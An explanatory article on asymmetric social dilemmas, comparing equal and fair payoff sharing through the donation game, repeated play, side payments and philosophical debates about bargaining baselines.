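# Equal and Fair Payoff Sharing in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas

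## What is an asymmetric social dilemma?

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each party gains by looking after itself, or is at least somewhat tempted to. Examples include neighbours trading favours and countries cutting their emissions. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, models such situations as games. Each player picks a move, and the combination of moves determines each player's payoff. In an asymmetric social dilemma, the players receive different payoffs in corresponding situations. For example, one neighbour may gain more from the favours than the other, or have to put more into them.

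*Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* notes that models of reciprocity have traditionally used interchangeable players, and that unequal players have drawn more attention only recently. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, observe that symmetry makes it easier for people to agree on what is fair. But Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, note that most real interactions give people different payoffs even when everyone cooperates. Two people in that position can aim for the same payoff, or for gains in proportion to what full cooperation would bring each of them. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, call the first aim equality and the second fairness.

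### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers them the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

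The game has four payoffs. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting is then always the better choice, because T > R if the other player cooperates and P > S if the other player defects. So two players who each follow their own interest end up with P, although both could have had R. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

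In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prison story later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The payoffs in that first experiment were already asymmetric. As Beckenkamp and colleagues point out, mutual cooperation paid one player 0.5 and the other 1, and mutual defection paid them 0 and 0.5 respectively.

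Unequal payoffs do not weaken the dilemma. Each inequality in T > R > P > S compares two payoffs of the same player, so the argument for defecting holds even if one player's payoffs are ten times the other's, or if the two players' payoffs have no common unit. Saying that the two players' payoffs are equal does require a common unit. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) call a social dilemma asymmetric if any of the four payoffs differs between the players. They also use "social dilemma" more broadly than "prisoner's dilemma", requiring only that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (T > R) or against a defector (P > S), and that some further conditions on mutual cooperation hold.

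### The donation game

The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, which is larger than c, and a defector does nothing. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, give the four payoffs as T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The game is easy to work with because cooperating costs c whatever the other player does.

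In the asymmetric donation game, the players can have different costs and benefits. Player X can give Y a benefit b_X at a cost of c_X, and Player Y can give X a benefit b_Y at a cost of c_Y. The subscript marks the giver. The table lists all four outcomes, with C for cooperate, D for defect, and X's move first. The numbers on the right come from Dimou and McAvoy's example, with b_X = 3, c_X = 1, b_Y = 2 and c_Y = 1.

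| Moves (X, Y) | X's payoff | Y's payoff | X in the example | Y in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | b_Y − c_X | b_X − c_Y | 1 | 2 |
| (C, D) | −c_X | b_X | −1 | 3 |
| (D, C) | b_Y | −c_Y | 2 | −1 |
| (D, D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because defecting saves the cost of cooperating, which is 1. If Y cooperates, X gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating; if Y defects, X gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Similarly, by defecting Y gets 3 instead of 2 if X cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if X defects. Yet both players prefer (C, C), where X gets 1 and Y gets 2, to (D, D), where both get 0.

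X gives more than Y but ends up with less, because X provides a benefit of 3 and gets only 2 back. Y's advantage is consistent. Y does better than X as the lone defector (3 against 2) and under mutual cooperation (2 against 1), and they do equally badly as the lone cooperator. Demir and colleagues show examples of other games in which the advantage passes from one player to the other depending on the outcome.

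Dimou and McAvoy require each gift to be worth more than it costs its giver, so b_X > c_X and b_Y > c_Y. This does not guarantee that mutual cooperation benefits both players, because X gives up c_X but receives b_Y. Suppose X can give up 5 to provide Y with 10, and Y can give up 1 to provide X with 2. Both gifts create value, but mutual cooperation leaves X with 2 − 5 = −3, so X would prefer mutual defection. A true dilemma also requires b_Y > c_X and b_X > c_Y.

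### Where the asymmetry comes from

Helping can be harder for one person than for another. McAvoy and Hauert describe two drivers on either side of a snowdrift on a slope. The cleared road is worth the same to both, but the driver who shovels uphill works harder than the one who shovels downhill.

Players can also differ in the benefit they give. Suppose two colleagues check each other's reports, and one is a trained editor. An hour of checking has the same cost for both, but the editor's hour is worth more. The running example is of this type, since both costs are 1, and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) uses the same equal-cost version as its main illustration. The benefit b_X may be large because X is good at helping or because Y badly needs help. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* treats a person's productivity and how much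 that person benefits as separate differences. The payoff table doesn't show which of the two makes b_X large, although someone judging who deserves what may want to know.

Players can also differ in their endowments, as when two flatmates pay into a shared household fund and one earns three times what the other does. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang study a version of this in a public goods game, in which players put part of their income into a common pot, the pot grows, and everyone shares the proceeds. In their unequal two-player games, one player receives 36 units every round and the other receives 12. Suppose every unit in the pot grows to 1.6 units and the players split the result evenly. If both contribute everything, the pot grows to 76.8 units and each takes 38.4. Their payoffs are equal, but compared with keeping their incomes, the richer player gains 2.4 units and the poorer player gains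 26.4.

Sometimes the players differ in how they fare when cooperation fails. If two flatmates both stop cleaning, the one who works from home suffers more than the one who is out all day. Demir and colleagues give a prison version, in which one suspect has a previous conviction that adds five years to the sentence in every outcome. If both suspects defect by confessing, that suspect serves seven years and the other serves two. The extra years don't change either suspect's incentives, because the difference between confessing and staying silent stays the same, but they do change the baseline for measuring each player's gains. The donation game doesn't have this asymmetry, because both players get 0 from mutual defection.

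Players can also differ in their power over each other. A landlord in a dispute can refuse to renew the lease, while the tenant can do little more than complain. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, built this into a repeated prisoner's dilemma by letting strong players punish harder than weak ones. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead gave one AI agent a dominant position in a group of four that drew on a shared resource. The agents ran on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Without a dominant agent, their payoffs were almost equal. With one, equality fell on average by 4.1% to 20.5%, depending on the set-up. In the set-up with the largest drop, equality fell by 44.8% among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but by only 4.2% among those running on its o3, so having power does not always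 mean using it. The donation game's table leaves out this kind of power, because punishing or taking is a further move beyond C and D.

### Playing more than once

If a game is played only once, a player's choice can't affect how the other player treats them later. In a repeated game it can, as long as neither player knows which round is the last. If both know, they will defect in that round, so cooperating in the round before can't lead the other player to cooperate next. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

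Theorists therefore usually assume that the game ends at random. After each round, it continues with probability λ (lambda), called the discount factor. There is always a first round, a second happens with probability λ, and a third with probability λ², so the average number of rounds is 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ). The game lasts five rounds on average with λ = 0.8 and ten with λ = 0.9. λ can also represent players' impatience, with the next round counting λ times as much as the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice between these interpretations makes little mathematical difference.

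If X earns u_0 in the first round, u_1 in the next and so on, X's payoff in the repeated game is

π_X = (1 − λ)·(u_0 + λ·u_1 + λ²·u_2 + …),

and Y's payoff π_Y has the same form. The factor 1 − λ turns the sum into a weighted average per round. Without it, long games would pay more simply for being long. With it, a pair who always cooperate in the running example get 1 and 2 for any λ, the same numbers as in the table.

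A player using tit-for-tat, the most famous rule for such games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The rule won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Suppose X plays tit-for-tat in the running example, with λ = 0.9, and Y always defects. X loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so π_X = 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, and π_Y = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Y would have earned 2 by always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, each act of cooperation lowers Y's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, which is worthwhile when 3λ > 1, or λ > 1/3. If instead Y plays tit-for-tat, X, the less favoured player, gives up 1 but gets only 2 back, and so needs a longer future for cooperation to be worthwhile, with λ above 1/2.

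### From cooperation rates to payoffs

In the donation game there is no need to follow every round, because it is enough to know how often each player cooperates. Let x_t be 1 if X cooperates in round t and 0 if not (or the probability of cooperating, if X decides by chance), and let X's cooperation rate be the discounted share of rounds in which X cooperates:

x = (1 − λ)·(x_0 + λ·x_1 + λ²·x_2 + …).

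Define y for Player Y in the same way. For endless games without discounting, Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses the plain long-run share of rounds. In any round t, X receives b_Y if Y cooperates and pays c_X if X does, so X's payoff in that round is b_Y·y_t − c_X·x_t. Weighting the rounds and adding them up gives

π_X = b_Y·y − c_X·x and π_Y = b_X·x − c_Y·y.

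In the running example, these become π_X = 2y − x and π_Y = 3x − y. In the tit-for-tat case, X cooperated only in the first round, so x = 0.1 and y = 0, which again gives payoffs of −0.1 and 0.3. This shortcut works only when costs and benefits simply add up. In the snowdrift game, two cooperators share the work, so the payoffs also depend on whether they cooperate in the same rounds.

We can plot each pair of payoffs as a point (π_X, π_Y), with π_X on the horizontal axis. As x and y each range from 0 to 1, the points fill a parallelogram whose corners are the four outcomes of a single round: (0, 0), (−1, 3), (1, 2) and (2, −1). This is the feasible set, the set of all payoff pairs that some way of playing can produce. Dimou and McAvoy put π_Y on the horizontal axis in their figures, an order they call unusual, so the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) has slope 2 here and slope 1/2 there.

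A payoff pair is Pareto efficient if no other feasible pair gives one player more without giving the other less. Mutual defection is not efficient, since (1, 2) is better for both players. Taking turns at cooperating is not efficient either, because without discounting it averages (0.5, 1), half of what each player gets from mutual cooperation. (In some other prisoner's dilemmas, those with T + S > 2R, taking turns beats mutual cooperation.) The efficient pairs lie on the two edges that meet at (1, 2). X always cooperates along the edge from (−1, 3) to (1, 2), and Y always cooperates along the edge from (1, 2) to (2, −1). Efficiency therefore requires only that at least one player, either X or Y, never defects. Even (−1, 3) is efficient, although X would be better off under mutual defection.

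The efficient payoff pairs that give neither player less than the mutual-defection payoff of 0 still range from (0, 2.5), where Y takes the whole gain, through (1, 2), to about (1.67, 0), where X does. Self-interest alone does not determine which pair the players reach, because of a classic result in game theory called the folk theorem. If the game is likely enough to continue, an equilibrium of the repeated game can sustain any feasible pair that gives both players more than mutual defection.

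## Why do equal payoffs and fair payoffs come apart?

In the running example, mutual cooperation pays X 1 and Y 2. If the players want to share their gains in that proportion, they can simply both cooperate. If they want equal payoffs, one of them has to do something else. Dimou and McAvoy represent each aim by a straight line in the space of payoff pairs. Equality is the line π_X = π_Y. Fairness is the line through mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and in the asymmetric donation game its equation is

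(b_X − c_Y)·π_X = (b_Y − c_X)·π_Y.

In the running example this becomes 2π_X = π_Y, so Y always gains twice as much as X. Dimou and McAvoy consider this the natural reference line for the game because it reflects the players' different costs and benefits. They call a player's strategy fair or equal if it keeps the payoffs on the corresponding line whatever the other player does. A pair of payoffs can also be fair or equal if it lies on the corresponding line, however the players reached it.

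### When the two lines coincide

If both players have the same benefit b and the same cost c, mutual cooperation pays each of them b − c. The fair line then runs from (0, 0) to (b − c, b − c), so it lies along the equality line. The same is true in any symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where the fair line runs from (P, P) to (R, R).

People who study symmetric games therefore never have to choose between the two aims, and many of them use "fair" for what Dimou and McAvoy call equality. For example, Nakamura and Ueda (2026), in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, call a strategy fair if it makes a player's payoff equal to the opponents' average payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* treats an outcome as fairer the smaller the gap between the two players' payoffs. McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025),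 in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, are more cautious and treat equal payoffs as a stand-in for fairness only in games they call exchangeable, where the players have no intrinsic differences.

A game can be exchangeable even if one player has an advantage in every round. McAvoy and colleagues describe a game with a blue player, a red player and a coin that alternates between the two colours. Whoever picks up the coin gains 1, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Cooperating means picking up only coins of one's own colour. If both cooperate, they take turns gaining 1 while the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.5. If both go for every coin, chance decides who gets it, and each averages 0. The line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is again the line of equal payoffs, because the advantage alternates between the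 players. In the running example, Y has the advantage in every round, so it never evens out.

The lines can also coincide when the players differ. Suppose X gives 3 at a cost of 1, as before, but Y gives 2.5 at a cost of 1.5. Mutual cooperation then gives X a payoff of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and Y a payoff of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. X's help still creates twice as much value as Y's (2 against 1), but the payoffs are equal because Y receives 0.5 more than X and has a cost 0.5 higher. In a donation game, a difference between the players' payoffs from mutual cooperation separates the two lines.

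### Fair payoffs mean equal conduct

The fair line has a simple interpretation in terms of what the players do. To find it, take the payoffs π_X = b_Y·y − c_X·x and π_Y = b_X·x − c_Y·y, where x and y are the cooperation rates, and put them into the two sides of the line's equation. The difference between the sides is

(b_X − c_Y)·(b_Y·y − c_X·x) − (b_Y − c_X)·(b_X·x − c_Y·y).

When we multiply this out, the terms containing b_X·c_X cancel, and so do those containing b_Y·c_Y. What remains is

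(b_X − c_Y)·π_X − (b_Y − c_X)·π_Y = (b_X·b_Y − c_X·c_Y)·(y − x).

Each benefit is larger than its giver's cost, so the first bracket on the right is positive and the right-hand side is zero exactly when x = y. The payoffs therefore lie on the fair line if and only if both players cooperate equally often.

In the running example the equation is 2π_X − π_Y = 5(y − x). We can check it on the earlier case where X played tit-for-tat against a player who always defected, with x = 0.1, y = 0, and payoffs of −0.1 for X and 0.3 for Y. The left side is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, and the right side is 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. The negative sign means that X cooperated more than Y, and so got less than the fair line would give X at Y's payoff.

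Fairness in this sense means that both players cooperate equally often, and their payoffs can be as unequal as the game makes them. If both players cooperate in half the rounds, X gets 0.5 and Y gets 1. If both always cooperate, they get 1 and 2. If X then becomes ten times better at helping, so that b_X is 30, mutual cooperation gives X 1 and Y 29. This is still fair by the definition, because both players still always cooperate. One might object to calling such a division fair, but the definition clearly requires only that neither player cooperates less than the other.

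"Equally often" refers to the discounted shares of rounds, in which earlier rounds count for more. If λ is 0.9 and Y cooperates only in the first round and X only in the second, then y = 0.1 and x = 0.09. Because X cooperates later than Y, the payoffs of 0.11 and 0.17 fall slightly off the line in X's favour. This small deviation matters for whether a player can enforce fairness alone.

Fairness also does not require the players to measure payoffs in the same unit, whereas equality does. If X counts in dollars and Y switches from dollars to cents, all of Y's payoffs grow a hundredfold, including the payoff from mutual cooperation. The slope of the fair line changes to match, and the condition for being on the line is still x = y.

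The link between fairness and conduct depends on how costs and benefits add up in the donation game. Suppose we change the running example so that Y gets 5 instead of 3 as the lone defector. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the fair line still runs from (0, 0) to (1, 2). If the players take turns cooperating (without discounting), X averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and Y averages (5 − 1)/2 = 2. They cooperate equally often, but Y gets four times as much as X, whereas on the fair line Y would get twice as much.

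### Equal payoffs need unequal conduct

For equality, we set the two payoffs equal to each other: b_Y·y − c_X·x = b_X·x − c_Y·y. Collecting the terms with x on one side and those with y on the other gives

x·(b_X + c_X) = y·(b_Y + c_Y).

Each sum in brackets is the amount by which the payoff gap shifts when one player cooperates. When X cooperates, X loses c_X and Y gains b_X, so the gap shifts by b_X + c_X in Y's favour. When Y cooperates, it shifts by b_Y + c_Y in X's favour. The payoffs are equal when these shifts cancel out over the whole game.

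In the running example, X's cooperation changes the payoff gap by 4 and Y's changes it by 3. Payoffs are equal when 4x = 3y, so X must cooperate three quarters as often as Y. The player who gets less from mutual cooperation always has to cooperate less often. X gets less when b_Y − c_X < b_X − c_Y, which rearranges to b_Y + c_Y < b_X + c_X, the same condition that makes x smaller than y.

Which player that is depends on where the asymmetry comes from. In the running example, the costs are the same and X earns less because X is the better helper, so equality requires the better helper to help less. Suppose instead that both players give a benefit of 4, but helping costs X 1 and Y 2. Mutual cooperation now pays X 3 and Y 2, and equality requires 5x = 6y. If X always cooperates, Y cooperates in five rounds out of six, and each gets about 2.33. Here the player with the higher cost helps less,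 which many people would find easier to accept.

### What equality costs

The equality condition fixes only the ratio of the cooperation rates, so many outcomes are equal. For example, if Y cooperates half the time and X three eighths of the time, each gets 0.625. In the best equal outcome, Y always cooperates and X cooperates three quarters of the time. Then π_X = 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and π_Y = 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, a total of 2.5. In the best fair outcome, both always cooperate, and X gets 1 and Y gets 2, a total of 3.

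Neither player receives the missing 0.5. Each time X cooperates, X gives up 1 and Y gains 3, which creates 2 units of value. When X defects in a quarter of the rounds, X keeps 0.25 more per round on average and Y receives 0.75 less, so their total falls by 0.5. Defecting thus works like a wasteful transfer from Y to X, in which X gains only a third of what Y loses.

The loss grows with the asymmetry. If b_X is 30, X's cooperation changes the payoff gap by 31 and Y's still changes it by 3, so keeping payoffs equal limits X to cooperating in fewer than 10% of rounds. Each player then gets about 1.9. Compared with mutual cooperation, X gains 0.9 and Y loses about 27.

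The point (1.25, 1.25) is Pareto efficient because Y already cooperates in every round, which puts it on the efficient edge from (1, 2) to (2, −1). Y could get more only if X cooperated more often, which would lower X's payoff. If X cooperated less often instead, Y would lose 3 for every 1 that X gained. The total payoff therefore falls along the edge, from 3 at (1, 2) to 1 at (2, −1).

X therefore prefers equality, which gives X 1.25 instead of 1, and Y prefers fairness, which gives Y 2 instead of 1.25. An outsider who wants the largest total would choose mutual cooperation, while one who wants the worse-off player to have as much as possible would choose 1.25 each.

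Someone who cares only about closing the payoff gap has no reason to prefer 1.25 each to mutual defection, where the gap is also zero. Mutual defection lies on the fair line too, so neither standard guarantees a good outcome by itself. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reports that, in simulations of the symmetric donation game, learners who tried only to reduce the gap tended to end up with equal but low payoffs against a selfish partner. The learning rule that did well also tried to raise the total payoff whenever the two payoffs were close enough.

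### Paying the difference

So far the players could only cooperate or defect. Suppose they can also transfer payoff to each other, and a unit is worth the same to both. If both cooperate in every round and Y then transfers 0.5 to X, each has 1.5 and the total is still 3.

| Outcome | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Total | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | Equality and fairness |
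| Both always cooperate | 1 | 2 | 3 | Fairness |
| Y always cooperates, X three quarters of the time | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | Equality |
| Both always cooperate, Y pays X 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Equality |

Once payments are possible, the equal outcome without payments is no longer efficient, because both players are better off with 1.5 than with 1.25. Equality and total payoff conflicted because there was no good way to move payoffs from Y to X. The players' interests still conflict, since Y would rather keep the 2, but Y now loses only as much as X gains.

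The payment also makes fairness depend on more than how the players act. When each receives 1.5, their payoffs are off the fair line even though both cooperate in every round.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes the general effect of side payments. The achievable payoff pairs fill a band between two parallel lines of slope −1. The total is constant along each line, and a payment moves the players along it. In the running example, the total ranges from 0 for mutual defection to 3 for mutual cooperation. The efficient pairs are now all those that total 3, and the players can divide that total however they like.

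In some games, players can't earn equal amounts unless one pays the other. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor moved to the airport, the first would earn $600 and the second $80, which is $280 more in total. The second vendor would lose $20 by moving, so would move only if paid more than that. The first vendor earns more than the second in all four combinations of places, so no mix of these combinations can make their earnings equal. But if the second vendor moves to the airport and the first pays the second $260, each ends up with $340.

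Payments can be useful even if some of what Y pays is lost, perhaps to fees or because X has less use for it. Withholding help wastes two thirds of what Y gives up, so a payment is the better way to reach equality as long as less than two thirds of it is lost.

The players need a way to make the payment binding, because once X has cooperated, Y is better off keeping the 0.5. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) handles this by adding deals to the game. A deal specifies what each player will do and how much money will change hands. If both players propose the same deal, it takes effect. Otherwise, each plays a backup move. In the running example, both could propose "we cooperate, and Y pays 0.5", with defection as the backup. They could also agree to cooperate with no payment, so deals make equal payoffs possible but don't determine whether the players should want them.

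Payments can also give players a reason to cooperate. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) shows this with a symmetric prisoner's dilemma in which players sign binding contracts before they move. Each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. This payment equals what a player loses by cooperating, so neither player gains by defecting any longer.

A similar contract can produce either equal or fair payoffs in the running example. Suppose Y promises X 1.75 for cooperating, and X promises Y 1.25. Without these payments, cooperating lowers each player's own payoff by 1, so both now do better by cooperating, whatever the other does and even in a single round. If both cooperate, Y pays X a net 0.5, and each ends up with 1.5. If they promise each other 1.25 instead, both still have a reason to cooperate, but the payments cancel out, so X gets 1 and Y gets 2.

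All of this assumes that the players can transfer what they care about. Kalai and Kalai note that their approach requires binding agreements and payoffs that work like money. Vendors can transfer their payoffs more easily than the two suspects in the prison story, because neither suspect can serve part of the other's sentence. When payoffs can be transferred, the players in the running example again choose between payoffs of 1 and 2, which have the larger total, and payoffs of 1.25 each.

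## Is the line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation a good standard of fairness?

The payments between X and Y assumed that a unit is worth the same to both players, but often nobody can tell whether it is. People can at least compare amounts of money, but game theorists usually treat a payoff as a utility, a number that represents how strongly a player prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with a way to build such numbers from people's choices between lotteries. Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a dinner out, and a dinner out to staying at home. If a guaranteed dinner is as good to her as a coin toss between the concert and staying at home, then dinner lies halfway between the other two on her scale. Her choices fit the numbers 0, 1 and 2 for home, dinner and concert as well as they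 fit 10, 60 and 110, and they don't determine how one of her units compares with one of anybody else's.

The best argument for the fair line is that it works without this comparison.

### Why the units don't matter

Let P_X and R_X be X's payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and P_Y and R_Y be Y's. If both players gain from mutual cooperation, the fair line consists of the payoff pairs for which

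(π_X − P_X)/(R_X − P_X) = (π_Y − P_Y)/(R_Y − P_Y).

Each side is the fraction of a player's possible gain that the player gets. In the running example, (0.5, 1) is on the line because X gets half of 1 and Y gets half of 2.

Now suppose we change both scales by replacing each of X's payoffs u with a_X·u + s_X and each of Y's payoffs u with a_Y·u + s_Y, where a_X and a_Y are positive. On the left side of the equation, s_X cancels in both differences, and a_X then cancels from the top and bottom. The same happens to s_Y and a_Y on the right. Both fractions keep their values, so the same outcomes lie on the line.

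Equality, by contrast, is not always preserved when the payoff scales change. After the change, payoffs are equal when a_X·π_X + s_X = a_Y·π_Y + s_Y, where π_X and π_Y are the old payoffs. This is the same condition as π_X = π_Y only if both players' scales change in the same way, with a_X = a_Y and s_X = s_Y.

For instance, suppose we halve all of Y's payoffs in the running example. Mutual cooperation now gives (1, 1), and the fair line becomes the line of equal payoffs. When Y always cooperates and X cooperates three quarters of the time, the payoffs change from (1.25, 1.25) to (1.25, 0.625). The players' preferences and conduct haven't changed, so anyone who wants equality has to say which scale is right.

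Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, tried to find the right scale for comparing the gains of two neighbours, a pianist and a jazz trumpeter, who disturb each other when they play at the same time. He assumed that each would gain equally by switching from his most cautious strategy to a particular incautious one while the other stayed cautious. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, objected that Braithwaite defended this assumption almost entirely with geometry, which might not convince the neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that nobody can favour one scale without making moral judgments. People who use the fair line don't need to choose a scale.

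Sometimes, though, we know something about how the players' units compare. If X is hungry and Y is rich, most people would say that a meal means more to X, but this can't affect the position of the line. When both payoffs are sums of money that matter about equally to two similar people, equality is well defined and this argument for the line is much weaker.

The argument also applies to other lines, because the proof requires only that both ends of the line are outcomes of the game. It would apply equally to the line from mutual defection, at (0, 0), to the outcome where X alone defects, at (2, −1), and nobody would call that line fair. The case for the fair line therefore also depends on whether mutual defection is a good starting point and mutual cooperation a good endpoint.

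### Should a better fallback earn a larger payoff?

Suppose mutual defection gives Y a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and all other payoffs stay the same. Y's payoffs are now 3, 2, 1 and −1, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. But the line now runs from (0, 1) to (1, 2), and the players gain equally along it, whereas Y gained twice as much as X along the original line.

Adding 1 to Y's payoff in every outcome would not change the slope of the line. The ends would move to (0, 1) and (1, 3), but Y would still gain 2 when X gains 1. The same is true for the suspect whose earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence. The slope changes only if the difference between mutual defection and mutual cooperation changes for one of the players.

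Both the original line and the one with equal gains pass through (1, 2), so the baseline affects what players get only when they don't always cooperate. When X gets 0.5, for example, Y gets 1 on the original line and 1.5 on the new one. Whether Y should get the extra 0.5 for having less to lose is a moral question.

Philosophers have debated this question mainly when discussing the social contract, the idea that people could justify rules by showing that everyone would agree to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any such theory has to describe the situation people would be in without an agreement.

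In Braithwaite's case, both neighbours play if they fail to agree. The noise is Luke's worst outcome, but Matthew dislikes silence even more than the noise. Matthew can therefore hold out for a better deal, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. If their attitudes to the noise had been reversed, Luke would have had the advantage. Yet tolerating noise better hardly seems a reason to deserve more evenings.

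Barry's *Theories of Justice* opens with this case and distinguishes a view that bases justice on the advantage everyone gets from limits on the pursuit of self-interest from one that bases it on impartiality. On the first view, Matthew's fallback clearly matters, because he has no self-interested reason to accept less than he would get without a deal. An impartial judge would want to know why he has the better fallback. Il Sole 24 Ore's *mind the Economy/ Justice 127* applies Barry's argument to delivery riders who take badly paid jobs because they would otherwise earn nothing. Both the rider and the platform gain, but the column concludes that an agreement does not prove the terms are just.

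Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a similar view from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls denied that "threat advantage" could be the basis of political justice, and thought that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to two neighbours who trade favours.

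It also seems to matter how Y came to have the better fallback. Suppose mutual defection pays X 0 and Y 1 because a cousin helps Y when X and Y stop helping each other. Now suppose Y has no cousin but takes tools worth 0.5 from X's shed when they both stop helping, so mutual defection pays X −0.5 and Y 0.5. The line from (−0.5, 0.5) to mutual cooperation at (1, 2) has slope 1 and also passes through (0, 1). So the cousin and the theft produce the same line, on which Y always gets 1 more than X.

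The economist James Buchanan would include theft in the baseline. His social contract starts from the "natural distribution" that people would reach in anarchy, where, as the economics website Econlib explains, they spend effort on taking things from each other and defending what they have. They can all gain by agreeing to stop, but each bargains from what they could seize and hold. Buchanan accepted the disturbing consequence, quoted in Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019), that even a "contract of slavery" could benefit both sides, because they would spend less on predation and defence.

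Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects this starting point and excludes anything people have gained by making others worse off. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) explains that the test is to compare each person's situation with what it would have been if the other person had been absent. Without X, Y would have no tools to take, so Gauthier's baseline in the theft case is (0, 0), which puts the players back on the original line. The cousin would help Y whether or not X existed, so Y's payoff of 1 still counts.

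According to Torek, Gauthier also argues on practical grounds that it would be irrational for X to keep an agreement that pays Y not to steal. Neither would benefit from going back to theft and defence, so Y's threat to steal again isn't credible. Paying would also encourage others to steal first and bargain later. The argument is weaker in a repeated game if Y can take the tools easily and X can't stop it, because Y might then carry out the threat.

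Torek objects that Gauthier's test protects less property than Gauthier thinks. In Buchanan's example, goods fall from the sky onto two people, and Gauthier would let each keep what lands on them. But if one person had been absent, that person's goods would have fallen on the ground, where the other could have picked them up. Taking those goods therefore passes the test. Similarly, it matters whether X made the tools or merely found them first.

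In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) argues against Gauthier that the right baseline is what would happen if the parties failed to agree, not what would have happened if they had never met. If Y would take the tools if there were no agreement, the theft seems to belong in the baseline after all.

Even this baseline can differ from mutual defection. In the hawk-dove game, which Dimou and McAvoy also study, two rivals compete for a resource worth 2. Two doves (peaceful players) share it and get 1 each. A hawk (an aggressive player) takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and get −1 each. If fighting counts as defecting, players who fail to agree won't necessarily both defect, because a player who faces a hawk does better to give way and get 0. In an unequal version of the game, the slope of the line would depend on how badly each player would do in a fight that both have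 reason to avoid.

None of these difficulties arises in the running example. A defector does nothing, so X and Y each get 0 whether they both defect, fail to agree, or never meet. Mutual defection is therefore hard to object to as the baseline in a donation game. In other games, anyone who calls the line fair has to defend that baseline first.

### What the gains are proportional to

Dimou and McAvoy describe fairness as proportional sharing, but the gains are proportional to what each player would get from mutual cooperation, not to what each player contributes. For X this is b_Y − c_X, which doesn't depend on b_X, the benefit that X gives. This is why X ends up with less than Y in the running example, despite giving more.

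This conflicts with equity theory, which the sociologist George Homans and the psychologist J. Stacy Adams developed in the 1960s. In equity theory, people consider an exchange fair if the ratio of what they get to what they put in is the same for everyone. The implications for X and Y depend on what counts as putting something in. The table shows some possibilities, assuming that both always cooperate, a unit is worth the same to both, and Y can pay X.

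| Standard | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Y pays X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fair line | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| In proportion to the cost each bears (1 to 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to the benefit each gives (3 to 2) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each gets the net value of their own help | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The net value of a player's help is the benefit to the other player minus the cost of helping. This is 3 − 1 = 2 for X and 2 − 1 = 1 for Y. If each player received the net value they create, the payoffs would be the reverse of those on the fair line.

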